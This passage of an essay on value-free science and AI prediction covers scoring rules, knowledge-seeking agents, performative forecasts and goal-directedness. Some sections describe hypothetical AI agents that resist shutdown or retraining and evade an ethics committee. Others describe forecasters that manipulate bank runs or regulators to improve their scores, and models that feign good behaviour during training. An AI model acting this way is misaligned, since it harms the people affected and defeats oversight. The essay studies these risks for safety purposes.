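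One might object that setting *T* to 1 is itself a moral judgement, because it treats harm to other people as something she may ignore. Dressel grants that it presupposes she may ignore such harm, but says this only restates what the value-free ideal already permits. He also distinguishes ignoring a harm from intentionally causing it. A funding agency, for example, may ignore how a rejection affects an applicant's career. The comparison is weaker for a program like COMPAS, since its developers sell it to influence what happens to defendants.

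Dressel partly agrees with Rudner about what the perfect scientist should do. If two options are equally good for science, she should choose the one that is better for the world, because this does not harm science. She could flip a coin and remain value-free, but she would give up a chance to do good for no reason. Such ties are more common than they sound, because scarce evidence often supports only a range of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.4. If one option is better for science, Dressel thinks the perfect scientist should choose it, although real scientists may sometimes have to put ethics first and should then say so openly.

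He also warns that values can overwhelm the evidence even if they only set the threshold. If wrongly accepting a hypothesis were 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold for accepting it would be a probability of 0.999. Evidence about a defendant's future will practically never justify that much confidence, so the verdict would be the same regardless of the evidence. A predictor that reports the probability separately avoids this problem, because everyone can still see what the evidence supports.

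### Error costs in training

Jeffrey's division of labour assumes that the probabilities are free of judgements about costs. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, traces where such judgements enter when people build programs that sort cases into two classes. His main example is a bank that wants to separate low-risk from high-risk borrowers. The engineers can assign a cost to each kind of mistake and train the program to minimise the total cost instead of the number of mistakes. A cautious bank assigns a high cost to lending to someone who won't repay, and an ambitious one to turning a good customer away. The two banks can then get different classifiers from the same records.

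If engineers don't specify how bad each kind of error is, they are still making a judgement, because they are in effect treating all errors as equally bad. If one patient in a hundred has cancer, a classifier that labels everyone healthy is right 99% of the time but useless.

Karaca argues that the cost of errors also matters when choosing between finished classifiers. If one detects more cancers and another raises fewer false alarms, the choice depends on how bad a missed cancer or a false alarm is for the people who will use them. But he argues that measuring how well a classifier fits the test data is purely factual, since it only requires comparing the predictions with the correct labels. He thinks this supports Jeffrey against Douglas.

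He also counts the choice of a performance measure as purely epistemic, which seems too generous. One measure he discusses, the F1 score, combines the share of actual cases that the classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. It works out as

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of cases the classifier rightly flags, and FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives. The formula fixes how much a missed cancer counts relative to a false alarm, whatever harm either one does. If a classifier finds 50 of 100 cancers and raises 50 false alarms, missing one more cancer lowers its score about three times as much as raising one more false alarm. An engineer who thinks that a missed cancer is a hundred times as bad has a reason to use something else, and that reason is not epistemic.

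The bank could follow Jeffrey by training a program to output probabilities, with no extra weight on either mistake, and applying its own threshold afterwards. This avoids the distortion in the double-weighted mole classifier, which gave a probability of one third when the true probability was one fifth. But the training still requires a penalty for inaccurate probabilities, called a scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the lowest average penalty by stating the true probability.

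The logarithmic penalty and squared error are both proper. Under squared error, the penalty for a forecast of *q* is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't. Suppose two forecasters assess ten defendants, all of whom reoffend. Forecaster A gives nine of them a probability of 0.99 and the tenth 0.001. Forecaster B gives all ten 0.65. With natural logarithms, the total penalties are as follows.

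| Scoring rule | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 9 × 0.01² + 0.999² = 1.00 | 10 × 0.35² = 1.23 |
| Logarithmic | 9 × 0.01 + 6.91 = 7.00 | 10 × 0.431 = 4.31 |

Lower scores are better, so A does better under squared error and B does better under the logarithmic rule. The facts about the defendants are the same in both rows.

This can happen because a forecaster's usefulness depends on the judge's detention threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of error is. A judge with a threshold of 0.8 would detain nine of the ten reoffenders by relying on A and none by relying on B. A judge with a threshold of 0.5 would detain nine with A and all ten with B.

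In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish showed that a proper scoring rule adds up the losses of imaginary users with every possible threshold, giving some thresholds more weight than others. To see how, scale the costs so that C_FP and C_FN sum to 1. A user with threshold *t* then loses *t* from a false positive and 1 − *t* from a false negative. If the forecast is *q* and the event happens, every user whose threshold is above *q* has failed to act. With weights *w*(*t*), their total loss is

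∫ (1 − *t*) *w*(*t*) d*t*, taken from *t* = *q* to *t* = 1.

If every threshold has the same weight, *w*(*t*) = 2, this comes to (1 − *q*)², the squared-error penalty. If *w*(*t*) = 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), it comes to −ln *q*, the logarithmic penalty. The logarithmic rule therefore puts much more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, with a threshold of 0.001 counting about 250 times as much as one of 0.5.

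People have thresholds near 0 when failing to act would be a disaster, as with failing to stop a bomb test that was going to set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Forecaster A's forecast of 0.001 is a serious failure for such users. Users with thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01 account for 2.30 of A's 7.00 points under the logarithmic rule, but only 0.02 of A's 1.00 under squared error.

Both rules reward stating the true probability, so with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the truth, it would make no difference which one the engineers used. The rules differ only in how they rank imperfect forecasts. But every real forecaster is imperfect, so a model with limited capacity may make different errors depending on the rule used to train it.

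The example shows that "be as accurate as possible" is an incomplete instruction for an imperfect forecaster, because someone still has to decide how to compare one inaccuracy with another. That decision need not have a moral motive. Engineers might choose the logarithmic scoring rule because it measures information in a natural way, or because it is convenient. Developers who know what the forecasts are for can choose a rule that emphasises their users' thresholds, but they need to know how bad those users think each error would be. Developers of a general-purpose predictor don't know who will rely on it, but the rule they choose will still give some users' errors more weight than others'.

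## An agent whose only goal is knowledge

A scoring rule measures how good a system's answers are, given the data it already has. But pursuing the truth also means acting to find it. A system that literally pursued only the truth would keep running experiments for as long as there was anything left to find out.

The computer scientist Laurent Orseau described such an agent mathematically in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). He started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI forecasts with Solomonoff's prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, where the reward is a number it receives from its environment. Orseau kept the forecasting and replaced the reward with knowledge. In his version, each hypothesis is a program that determines what the agent will observe after any series of actions. Each observation rules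 out every program with a different output, and the agent chooses actions to minimize the total prior probability of the programs that remain.

This agent learns most when it is most surprised, so it has the same weakness for coin tosses as a machine that simply collects as many bits as it can. Orseau admitted in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that it might treat noise as information and stare at a detuned television for ever. To fix this, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, let the hypotheses assign probabilities to observations. They measured knowledge by how far an observation *E* changes the agent's probabilities for the hypotheses:

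information gain = Σ P(*H* | *E*) log₂ [P(*H* | *E*) / P(*H*)],

added up over every hypothesis *H*. The agent can't know beforehand what it will observe, so it averages the gain over the possible observations, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is. It then chooses the actions with the highest average.

Suppose the agent sees a 50% chance that a sleeping pill impairs driving the next morning, and has time for one experiment on one volunteer.

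| Experiment and possible result | Chance of the result if the pill impairs driving | Chance if it doesn't | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin: heads | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Ask the volunteer how she feels: drowsy | 60% | 40% | 0.03 bits |
| Test her in a simulator: she leaves her lane | 80% | 20% | 0.28 bits |
| Test her on a motorway: she leaves her lane | 95% | 5% | 0.71 bits |

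Each of these results has an overall probability of one half, so an agent that only sought unpredictable observations would have no reason to prefer the motorway to the coin. The 2013 agent sends the volunteer onto the motorway. If she leaves her lane, the probability it assigns to the pill impairing driving rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and the gain is 0.95 log₂ 1.9 + 0.05 log₂ 0.1 = 0.71 bits. The formula has no term for what happens to her or to other drivers.

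Orseau and his colleagues showed that their agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, doesn't count noise as information, and avoids traps it could never escape. They focused on the case where the hypotheses include every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, weighted by Solomonoff's prior. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, notes that knowledge is an objective quantity only once the hypotheses and prior are chosen. For example, an agent that started out 99% sure that the pill impairs driving would expect to gain only 0.04 bits from the motorway test, and would probably study something else.

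### What else a knowledge-seeker has reason to want

Unlike the digit reader, this agent has both a goal in the full sense and an intention. Its goal is to know the world better, and if someone locked the simulator room, it would look for a key or another test. It has an intention because it calculates how much it would learn from each action and acts on the result.

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, compared the knowledge-seeker with three other ideal agents, which seek reward, a fixed goal or correct predictions. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. The reward-seeker uses the box to give itself the maximum reward. The prediction-seeker feeds itself a sequence it can always predict, so it no longer observes the world. Only the knowledge-seeker has no lasting use for the box, since an agent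 learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. This is an advantage in a machine meant to keep track of the facts. Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for a general AI, but they did not consider how it would treat people.

They did find that the knowledge-seeking agent "also tries to survive". When they allowed the environment to alter the agent's code, the agent had to prevent this to keep choosing informative actions. It does not seek survival alone, because merely existing teaches it nothing. But anyone who wanted to switch it off or retrain it would threaten its future learning.

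AI safety researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different goals have reasons to acquire the same means. Computers, telescopes, money and freedom to experiment would all help a knowledge-seeker. If an ethics committee forbids the motorway test, the best experiment left is the simulator, so getting round the committee is worth more than 0.4 bits to the agent. The agent might still comply, perhaps because it would learn almost as much from a long series of simulator tests, but not out of concern for the volunteer.

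### Exploration and irreversible harm

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a related result about agents that explore to collect reward. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any environment that a program can describe, its expected reward eventually approaches the best it could get from wherever it has ended up. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. If it gave up some course of action for good, it would fall short in an environment where one more attempt would have brought maximum reward forever, and the guarantee has to cover that environment too.

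Suppose the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to do something that has at least a 1% chance of causing some event, such as its own destruction. After 500 attempts, the chance that the event has not happened is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is less than 1%, and with endless attempts it falls to zero. So with probability 1, either the event happens or the opportunities to cause it run out. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or, in Cohen and colleagues' term, incapacitated. The theorem covers any event, so it also applies to killing a bystander. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he sensibly never tried, so he could not settle the question.

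The proof assumes that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. It also concerns infinite time and gives no date by which the harm occurs. An agent can avoid the result by giving up the guarantee, as AIXI does when it judges that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

The theorem does not directly cover Orseau's agents, which don't seek reward. But two of the three asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss explore as a knowledge-seeker does, by maximising expected information gain. A pure knowledge-seeker avoids traps that would end its own learning, but this does not protect the volunteer on the motorway. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor, possibly a human, and consults the mentor less and less as it learns. In the long run it does at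 least as well as the mentor. Mentee's safety depends on the mentor's judgement about what is too dangerous to try, which curiosity does not provide.

### Musk's argument that curiosity would protect humanity

Elon Musk said in July 2023, when speaking about his new company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, that a maximally curious and truthful AI was probably the safest kind. His reason was that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". According to Fortune (2023), he added that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting than humanity.

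Musk gave a fuller version in February 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Elon Musk*. He said an AI has to exist to understand the universe, so an AI with that mission would want intelligence to last and spread. It would also be curious about where humanity is going. If it eliminated us, it would lose that information and gain only the material for a tiny number of extra robots. He described these as probabilities, not certainties, and said he did not expect humans to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are.

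Patel pointed out that humans try to understand the universe without expanding the territory of chimpanzees. Musk replied that we have set up protected zones for chimpanzees even though we could have exterminated them. Patel asked why an AI would find humans more interesting than whatever it could turn them into. Musk said that more copies of the same robot would add very little. Patel answered that the AI could build a million different kinds.

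Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, arguing that an AI that maximises something will compare humanity with every other use of the same resources, so it isn't enough for us to be more interesting than rocks. He added that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI that cared about truth above all would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths.

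Musk could use Orseau's work to answer one of these objections. A prediction-seeker would prefer a world without unpredictable people, but a knowledge-seeker gains nothing from a world it already understands. Human extinction would also rule out every later experiment on humans, so a knowledge-seeker has some reason to put it off. That reason weakens as the agent learns more about us, though, and it has to outweigh everything the agent could learn by using our land and energy differently. An agent that wants to keep us available for study could also still harm us in experiments, as biologists do with mice.

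Musk does not seem to rely on curiosity alone. He told Patel that he would remind Grok to expand human consciousness. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 reports in *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) that, in an interview released on 1 December 2026, he suggested an AI's objective could be to maximise the freedom of action of all humans taken together. Both goals have moral content, and an AI that needed them to be safe would not be pursuing only the truth.

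### Whether learning requires action

Since the danger comes from acting, one might build a machine that only reads and watches. A common objection is that such a machine could never understand the world, because it cannot learn what causes what from observation alone.

Suppose a survey finds that 40% of people both sleep badly and feel low, 40% do neither, 10% only sleep badly and 10% only feel low. In one model, poor sleep causes low mood. Half of people sleep badly, which leads to low mood in 80% of them, while 20% of good sleepers also feel low. In another model, low mood causes poor sleep. Half of people feel low, which leads to poor sleep in 80% of them, while 20% of the others also sleep badly. Both models predict exactly the survey's figures, so an ideal learner that gave them even odds at the start would still give them even odds after the same survey of a billion people.

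The models make different predictions about interventions. If researchers wake people at random through the night, so that all of them sleep badly, the first model predicts that 80% will feel low. The second predicts 50%, the same as before, because in that model sleep doesn't affect mood.

So something has to intervene, but it doesn't have to be the learner. If researchers toss a coin to decide which volunteers to wake, and publish the volunteers' moods, a system that reads the results can learn as much as one that ran the trial, as long as it knows the volunteers were chosen by coin toss. Semmelweis intervened when he had medical students wash their hands, and people have been learning from the death rates he recorded ever since. Medical journals, engineering reports and cookery forums are full of accounts of what happened when somebody changed something.

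Explicit assumptions can also help rule out some causal theories. If causes come before their effects, a mood recorded on Monday can't be the result of a bad night on Tuesday, although some third thing might still have caused both. Patterns among three or more variables can also help. Rain and the use of a lawn sprinkler might be uncorrelated with each other, even though each is correlated with wet grass. If wet grass caused rain, running the sprinkler would tend to bring rain, and the two would be correlated. A system could therefore reject that theory by observation alone, provided it assumed that no other influence exactly cancelled the correlation. Such assumptions can be false, but like Haüy's principle about crystals, they are claims about how the world works.

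The records available to a passive system are incomplete, because people have not run every useful experiment and they publish some results more readily than others. Where the records can't distinguish between hypotheses, the system can only report even odds and state which experiment would separate them. An agent that could run that experiment immediately would often learn faster. Designers of a goal-free predictor such as Scientist AI have to accept this disadvantage, but the objection doesn't show that a passive system can't learn about causes.

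### Truth as a standard and truth as an outcome

A predictor could calculate the same figure of 0.71 bits for the motorway test as the knowledge-seeker. It would output the figure if someone asked for it, and people could decide that the test was too dangerous. The knowledge-seeker would instead treat the figure as a reason to put the volunteer in the car.

Truth is a standard for the predictor's outputs. If the evidence supports even odds and the predictor reports them, it has met the standard and has no reason to change anything. For the knowledge-seeker, truth is an outcome to bring about, so when the evidence supports only even odds, it will act to resolve the uncertainty.

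Musk uses "truth-seeking" to mean both reasoning accurately and acting in order to gain knowledge. He told Patel that Grok should start from axioms as close to true as possible, avoid contradictions, and draw conclusions that follow with the right probability. A system could do this without any preference about whether humanity survives. His argument for safety depends on a system that acts in order to understand the universe, because only such a system would have a reason to keep us around. It would also have reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off.

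The outcome also needs defining, because "understand the universe" doesn't specify who must understand it. Mowshowitz observes that the goal requires humans if humans must be the ones who understand, but not if any mind can. If the outcome is a high rate of correct predictions, an agent can achieve it by making the world more predictable, as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker does with its own observations. Even if a forecaster has no goal, its forecasts can come true because people act on them.

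## A forecaster whose forecasts change the outcome

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI predictor's forecast of the probability that a local bank will suffer a run this month. In a run, so many customers withdraw their money at once that the bank runs out of cash. If the newspaper publishes a forecast below 50%, or none at all, customers stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it publishes 50% or more, they panic and the chance rises to 99%.

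| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.13 |
| 70% | 99% | 0.094 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |

The forecasts of 30% and 70% are wrong once published, but those of 10% and 99% are right. If the newspaper published 10% in a hundred such towns, about ten banks would suffer a run, and if it published 99%, about ninety-nine would. Both forecasts are calibrated, so even a predictor that knew everything in the table would have no factual reason to publish one rather than the other.

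The expected squared error for the 99% forecast is about a ninth of that for the 10% forecast, because a nearly certain event is easier to forecast than one that happens one time in ten. Selecting a forecaster for its score therefore pushes it towards causing the run, although nobody gave it that aim. The logarithmic penalty has the same effect (0.056 against 0.325). Both penalties favour the most predictable outcome, which need not be harmful. If a reassuring forecast cut the chance of a run to 0.5%, its expected squared error would be about 0.005, so it would score better than the 99% forecast. An engineer could also pick a proper scoring rule that favours the 10% forecast, by giving most weight to users who act only when they are nearly certain, but the choice of rule would then determine whether the bank survives.

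*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* notes that a history of accuracy seems to be a reason to favor a predictor, even when nobody can explain its success. In this case, the newspaper that ruined the banks would have the better record.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. As *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) recounts, Franco Modigliani and others proved in 1954 that a forecast can influence the outcome and still be calibrated. This is possible whenever the chance of the event changes continuously with the forecast, because the two must then be equal somewhere between 0% and 100%. If the chance jumps, they may never be equal. Suppose a government guarantees deposits whenever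 the published forecast of a bank run is 50% or higher. If the guarantee cuts the chance of a run from 80% to 20%, no published forecast can be correct.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning with *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Let *f*(*q*) be the chance of a run after the newspaper publishes *q*. A forecast is stable if, given the outcomes that publishing it produces, no other number would score better. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, this means that *q* = *f*(*q*). A forecast is optimal if publishing a different number, and so changing the outcomes, would not lead to a better score. Both 10% and 99% are stable, but only 99% is optimal.

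An optimal forecast can also be one that isn't stable. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a bank whose customers react more gradually:

*f*(*q*) = *q* − 1.5(*q* − 0.1)(*q* − 0.6)(*q* − 0.9).

The stable forecasts here are 10%, 60% and 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected squared error of 0.09. If the newspaper publishes 100%, the chance of a run is 94.6% and the expected squared error is only 0.054. The forecaster therefore gets its best score by forecasting 100%, even though it calculates that the chance is lower.

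This is consistent with the usual guarantee that proper scoring rules reward honesty, because that guarantee assumes the forecaster cannot influence the event. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), John McCarthy made the assumption explicit in 1956. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that without it, under fairly mild conditions on how people respond, the optimal forecast almost never matches the resulting probabilities. For events with two outcomes, special scoring rules can make the mismatch arbitrarily small, but they have to penalize errors enormously more at some probabilities than at others, and the forecaster would still prefer one stable forecast to another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small mismatch.

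Some machine learning researchers say forecasters should aim for the optimal forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) points out that stable models can perform very badly, and recommends directly minimising the error that follows deployment. This is reasonable when the forecast's influence is harmless, but in the bank example it means publishing the 99% forecast.

### How training could reward influence

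Ordinary training compares a forecast with a recorded outcome and adjusts the model as if that outcome were fixed. Suppose the newspaper retrains its predictor after each round of results. If the first forecast is 45%, runs follow in a tenth of cases, so the next forecast moves to 10% and stays there. If the first forecast is 55%, later ones move to 99% and stay there. The first forecast determines where later ones settle, and the training process never compares the two final forecasts.

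Comparing the predictors' records changes this. Suppose a newspaper chain starts fifty predictors at 45% and fifty at 55%, each in a different town, and after a year keeps the half with the lowest errors. Most of those it keeps will have caused runs, and a few will be calm ones whose towns happened to have no run that year. This would happen even if no predictor had any information about its own influence.

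"The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a story that the AI safety researcher Abram Demski published on the forum LessWrong in October 2019, made this worry well known. It imagines an all-purpose predictor, built only to reduce prediction error, that might make self-fulfilling prophecies. Repeated feedback can lead the predictor to a self-consistent forecast even if the training procedure isn't looking for one. A predictor that predicts the feedback could arrive at such a forecast without those repetitions, so some of the search would happen inside the predictor. A reply to the story, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, adds that the predictor need not model itself in detail and might rely on a rough generalisation, such as that this newspaper's warnings usually come true.

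The parable shows how such behaviour could arise, but not that it does. A model could also arrive at a self-consistent forecast without preferring the one with the best score. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists ways that preference could develop. A model might learn to search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. A model trained only on historical data might also start to exploit its influence once it is in use and knows it can affect the outcome.

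A predictor that searches in this way has a goal, because it selects forecasts to bring about a good score. The fifty predictors that the chain kept need not have one. The two kinds would behave differently if customers became less nervous, so that an alarming forecast raised the chance of a run only to 60%. An honest forecast of 60% would have an expected error of 0.24, so a searching predictor that learned of the change would switch to 10%, and the town would stay calm. A predictor without a goal would keep publishing 99% until someone retrained it, and would then settle at 60%.

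*Joint Scoring Rules* also tested trained predictors in a toy environment where a decision-maker asks what would happen under each possible action and then chooses one. These forecasts can't change what an action does, but they can change which action the decision-maker chooses. Suppose a regulator can guarantee a bank's deposits, which leaves a 10% chance of a run, or do nothing, which leaves a 99% chance. A single predictor gets a better score if the regulator does nothing, because the outcome is then nearly certain. It can bring this about by forecasting that the guarantee is certain to fail. The regulator then won't try the guarantee, so nobody will find out that the forecast was false.

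The proposed solution is to use two predictors and reward each only for doing better than the other. Steering the regulator towards the more predictable outcome then helps both equally, so neither is rewarded for it. In the experiment, this training made the predictors more accurate, led to better decisions, and could remove manipulative behaviour they had already learned. The result shows that training can produce and remove such manipulation in a simple setting, but we can't estimate from it how often this would happen in a large model.

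Predictors already in use influence what they predict. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) gives the examples of content recommendations, which can be self-fulfilling, and traffic forecasts, which can be self-negating because drivers avoid the roads predicted to be busy. Neither example shows that a predictor chose its forecasts to exploit this influence.

### Training only on past data

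One remedy is to train a predictor on a fixed set of past records and never reward or select it for what happens after people read its forecasts. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make this a requirement for Scientist AI and call it consequence-invariant training. Under this requirement, the newspaper chain could not choose which predictors to keep based on how accurate their forecasts were over a year in use.

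This removes the incentive that training would otherwise create. A model could still generalise in an unwanted way, because the rule governs what training rewards and doesn't directly check what the model learned. The rule also doesn't settle which forecast the newspaper should publish. An accurate predictor would put the chance of a run at 10% if the newspaper prints 10%, and at 99% if it prints 99%.

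Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add later outcomes to the data for a new training run. If the newspaper's forecasts caused some of those outcomes, the new model will learn from data that the old model helped to shape, but training still won't reward that influence.

### Asking what would happen if nobody read the forecast

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the more pessimistic assumption that an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, already has the goal of maximizing its reward and would manipulate its readers to do so. They propose hiding its answer from everyone on a small, random share of occasions. On those occasions, an automatic system rewards the oracle for accuracy once the outcome is known. On all others, the oracle gets no reward and is switched off before anyone reads the answer.

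The oracle can therefore earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. If *E* is the event that the answer stays hidden, the oracle's best answer to a question about a quantity *F* is the expected value of *F* given *E*. In the bank example this is 10%, because customers stay calm when they see no forecast. The oracle then has no incentive to cause a run, as long as it can't tamper with the automatic scoring.

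The weakness is that the answer describes what would happen if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's forecast was public, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6 without a forecast, the ideal answer is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. During training, the network's errors fell to zero only when its forecasts were hidden.

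*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that a forecast that stops being true can be exactly the warning people need. In the town where the government guarantees deposits after an alarming forecast, the oracle would put the chance of a run at 80%. The guarantee would then lower that chance to 20%. The published forecast would no longer be accurate, but it would have helped to prevent the run.

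The design also needs questions that a machine can score without human help. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to make sure the treatment gets tested even when the answer stays hidden. People also must not put the same question to a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first might then predict how they will react to the second one's answer. If a newspaper's readers expect a forecast every month, a missing one could itself cause alarm.

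The oracle does not have to judge whether a bank run would be bad. But someone still has to decide, knowing how readers will respond, that the right forecast to publish is the one that describes what would happen if no forecast were published.

### Choosing openly among self-consistent forecasts

The newspaper could instead list every forecast that would remain correct after publication and let someone choose. Bengio and colleagues assign this choice to the software around their predictor. For each candidate *q*, the software queries the predictor for the chance of a run if the newspaper publishes *q*, and keeps *q* if the predicted chance is also *q*. If there are several such forecasts, it picks one by "explicit, audited criteria", which are mainly about safety. If there are none, it can choose a forecast with the smallest gap between *q* and the predicted chance.

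This procedure alone does not remove the incentive. If the software picked the forecast with the lowest expected error, it would publish 99% and cause the run. But people can read the software's criterion and object to it, which they couldn't do if the preference had developed inside the predictor during training.

A sensible criterion would select 10%, because a run would cost people their savings. That is a value judgement made by whoever sets the criterion. The newspaper can't avoid it by printing both self-consistent forecasts and letting readers decide, because readers would react to that article too. It could publish nothing, which also leaves the chance of a run at 10%, but it would be doing so out of the same concern for people's savings.

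## A language model trained to predict text

A language model is also a forecaster, but it forecasts words. For each position in a text, it outputs a probability for every possible next word, and training compares these with the word the writer actually used. (In practice, models predict tokens instead of whole words.) Over a text of *N* words, the training objective, called the loss, is

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(next word | preceding text),

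where the sum runs over all *N* positions. This is the logarithmic penalty from the mole classifier, averaged over words, and training adjusts the model to lower it.

The loss is lower when the model's predictions better match what people write, whether or not it is true. Suppose that when people write "The capital of Australia is", they continue with "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 on that word. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has a higher loss, 1.39, even though Canberra is the right answer. Training would therefore make the second model more like the first.

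Knowing the truth helps with prediction. A model can lower its loss by learning that atlases list Canberra as Australia's capital and that careless quiz contestants answer Sydney, which requires information about both the right answer and the common mistake. A language model may therefore contain a lot of accurate information and still output a falsehood when that is the likely continuation.

Unlike the newspaper chain's predictors, a language model gets no reward during this training for making the world or later text easier to predict, because the text is fixed.

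### Three accounts of the trained model

On the simplest account, the trained model has no goals. Like the digit reader, it is just a fixed rule, in its case one that turns text into probabilities. Unlike the digit reader, however, it can write plans. When continuing a story about a jewel thief, it can produce a detailed scheme for getting past the guards, and revise the scheme when the story adds an alarm.

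Since 2022 some AI safety researchers have explained this by describing language models as simulators. On their account, the goals belong to the characters in the text. If the story introduces a detective, the same model will write equally good plans for catching the thief. It favours neither character, much as the laws of physics favour neither the getaway car nor the police car. The characters can still cause harm. For example, if a developer connects the model to an email account, a character's threatening email can reach a real person.

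Predicting a text can be harder than writing it, so the word "simulator" is misleading if it suggests that the model only copies what people do. For example, a web page might list large numbers, each followed by the two prime numbers that divide it. The writer could have multiplied the primes to get each large number, but a model has to factor that number to predict the primes. Training could therefore favour models that do some kind of internal search.

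In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that such a search might have its own aims. They described an internal optimiser, a trained model that searches through options for the one that best meets some criterion. Training checks only the model's outputs, so the criterion could be anything that happened to produce good outputs during training. Evolution, for example, selected humans for having descendants, but humans want food, company and sex, and many use contraception. In the most worrying case, a model with a long-term aim would detect that it was in training and predict well to keep training from changing that aim.

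An internal search does not have to serve an aim in the world. A model might search for a strong chess move when the text records a grandmaster's game, and for a plausible blunder when it records a beginner's. The model would then have no preference about who wins.

The first two accounts differ mainly in whether it is useful to talk about characters. Both imply that the text will lead towards different outcomes when the prompt changes. If the model had an aim of its own, its text should favor some outcome across prompts, even where this made its predictions worse. For example, a model with a hidden aim of increasing the number of computers in the world might continue stories about a monk, a miser and a fisherman by having all three buy computers, more often than human writers would given the same openings. A researcher could look for this difference. The test would miss a model that pursued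 its aim only when it calculated that nobody was checking, so researchers also want to examine what happens inside models.

### When behaviour is evidence of a goal

Showing that a system behaves as if it wants something reveals little, because the same is true of any system. A stone behaves as if it wants to stay where it is. Whatever a system does, someone can invent a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome) that gives the highest number to that behavior.

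MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, make the test harder to pass. They ask how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular outcome than by assuming that it acts at random. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Someone who guesses at random gives each move a probability of 0.5, for an average log probability of ln 0.5 = −0.69. Someone who assumes an imperfect cheese-seeker can do better:

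0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese and one that always runs away from it both score 0.69, because their responses to the cheese are perfectly predictable.

The result depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. If those outcomes include the system's own actions, every system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, for the same reason that the stone seems to want to stay put. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative. The researcher would have to consider something the text affects, such as whether a reader buys a sleeping pill. A low score might then mean only that the researcher had picked the wrong outcome. The score also covers only the situations tested, and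 the model may behave differently in others.

The paper's experiments used small grid worlds, in which a simulated agent moves from square to square, rather than language models. Reaching an easy target is weak evidence that a system was aiming for it. When the researchers enlarged the target area, agents that reached it by the best route scored lower for pursuing it, because many routes now led there.

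*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that is easier to compute. It is based on whether a system's behaviour is close to the best possible for many sparse reward functions, which give a reward in only a few situations.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective, because it only shows how well a formal model fits the system. They ask whether a mouse in a maze wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If the maze has no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese may be indistinguishable from one wandering about. The measure also becomes impractical to calculate once two mice react to each other, as a chatbot and its user do.

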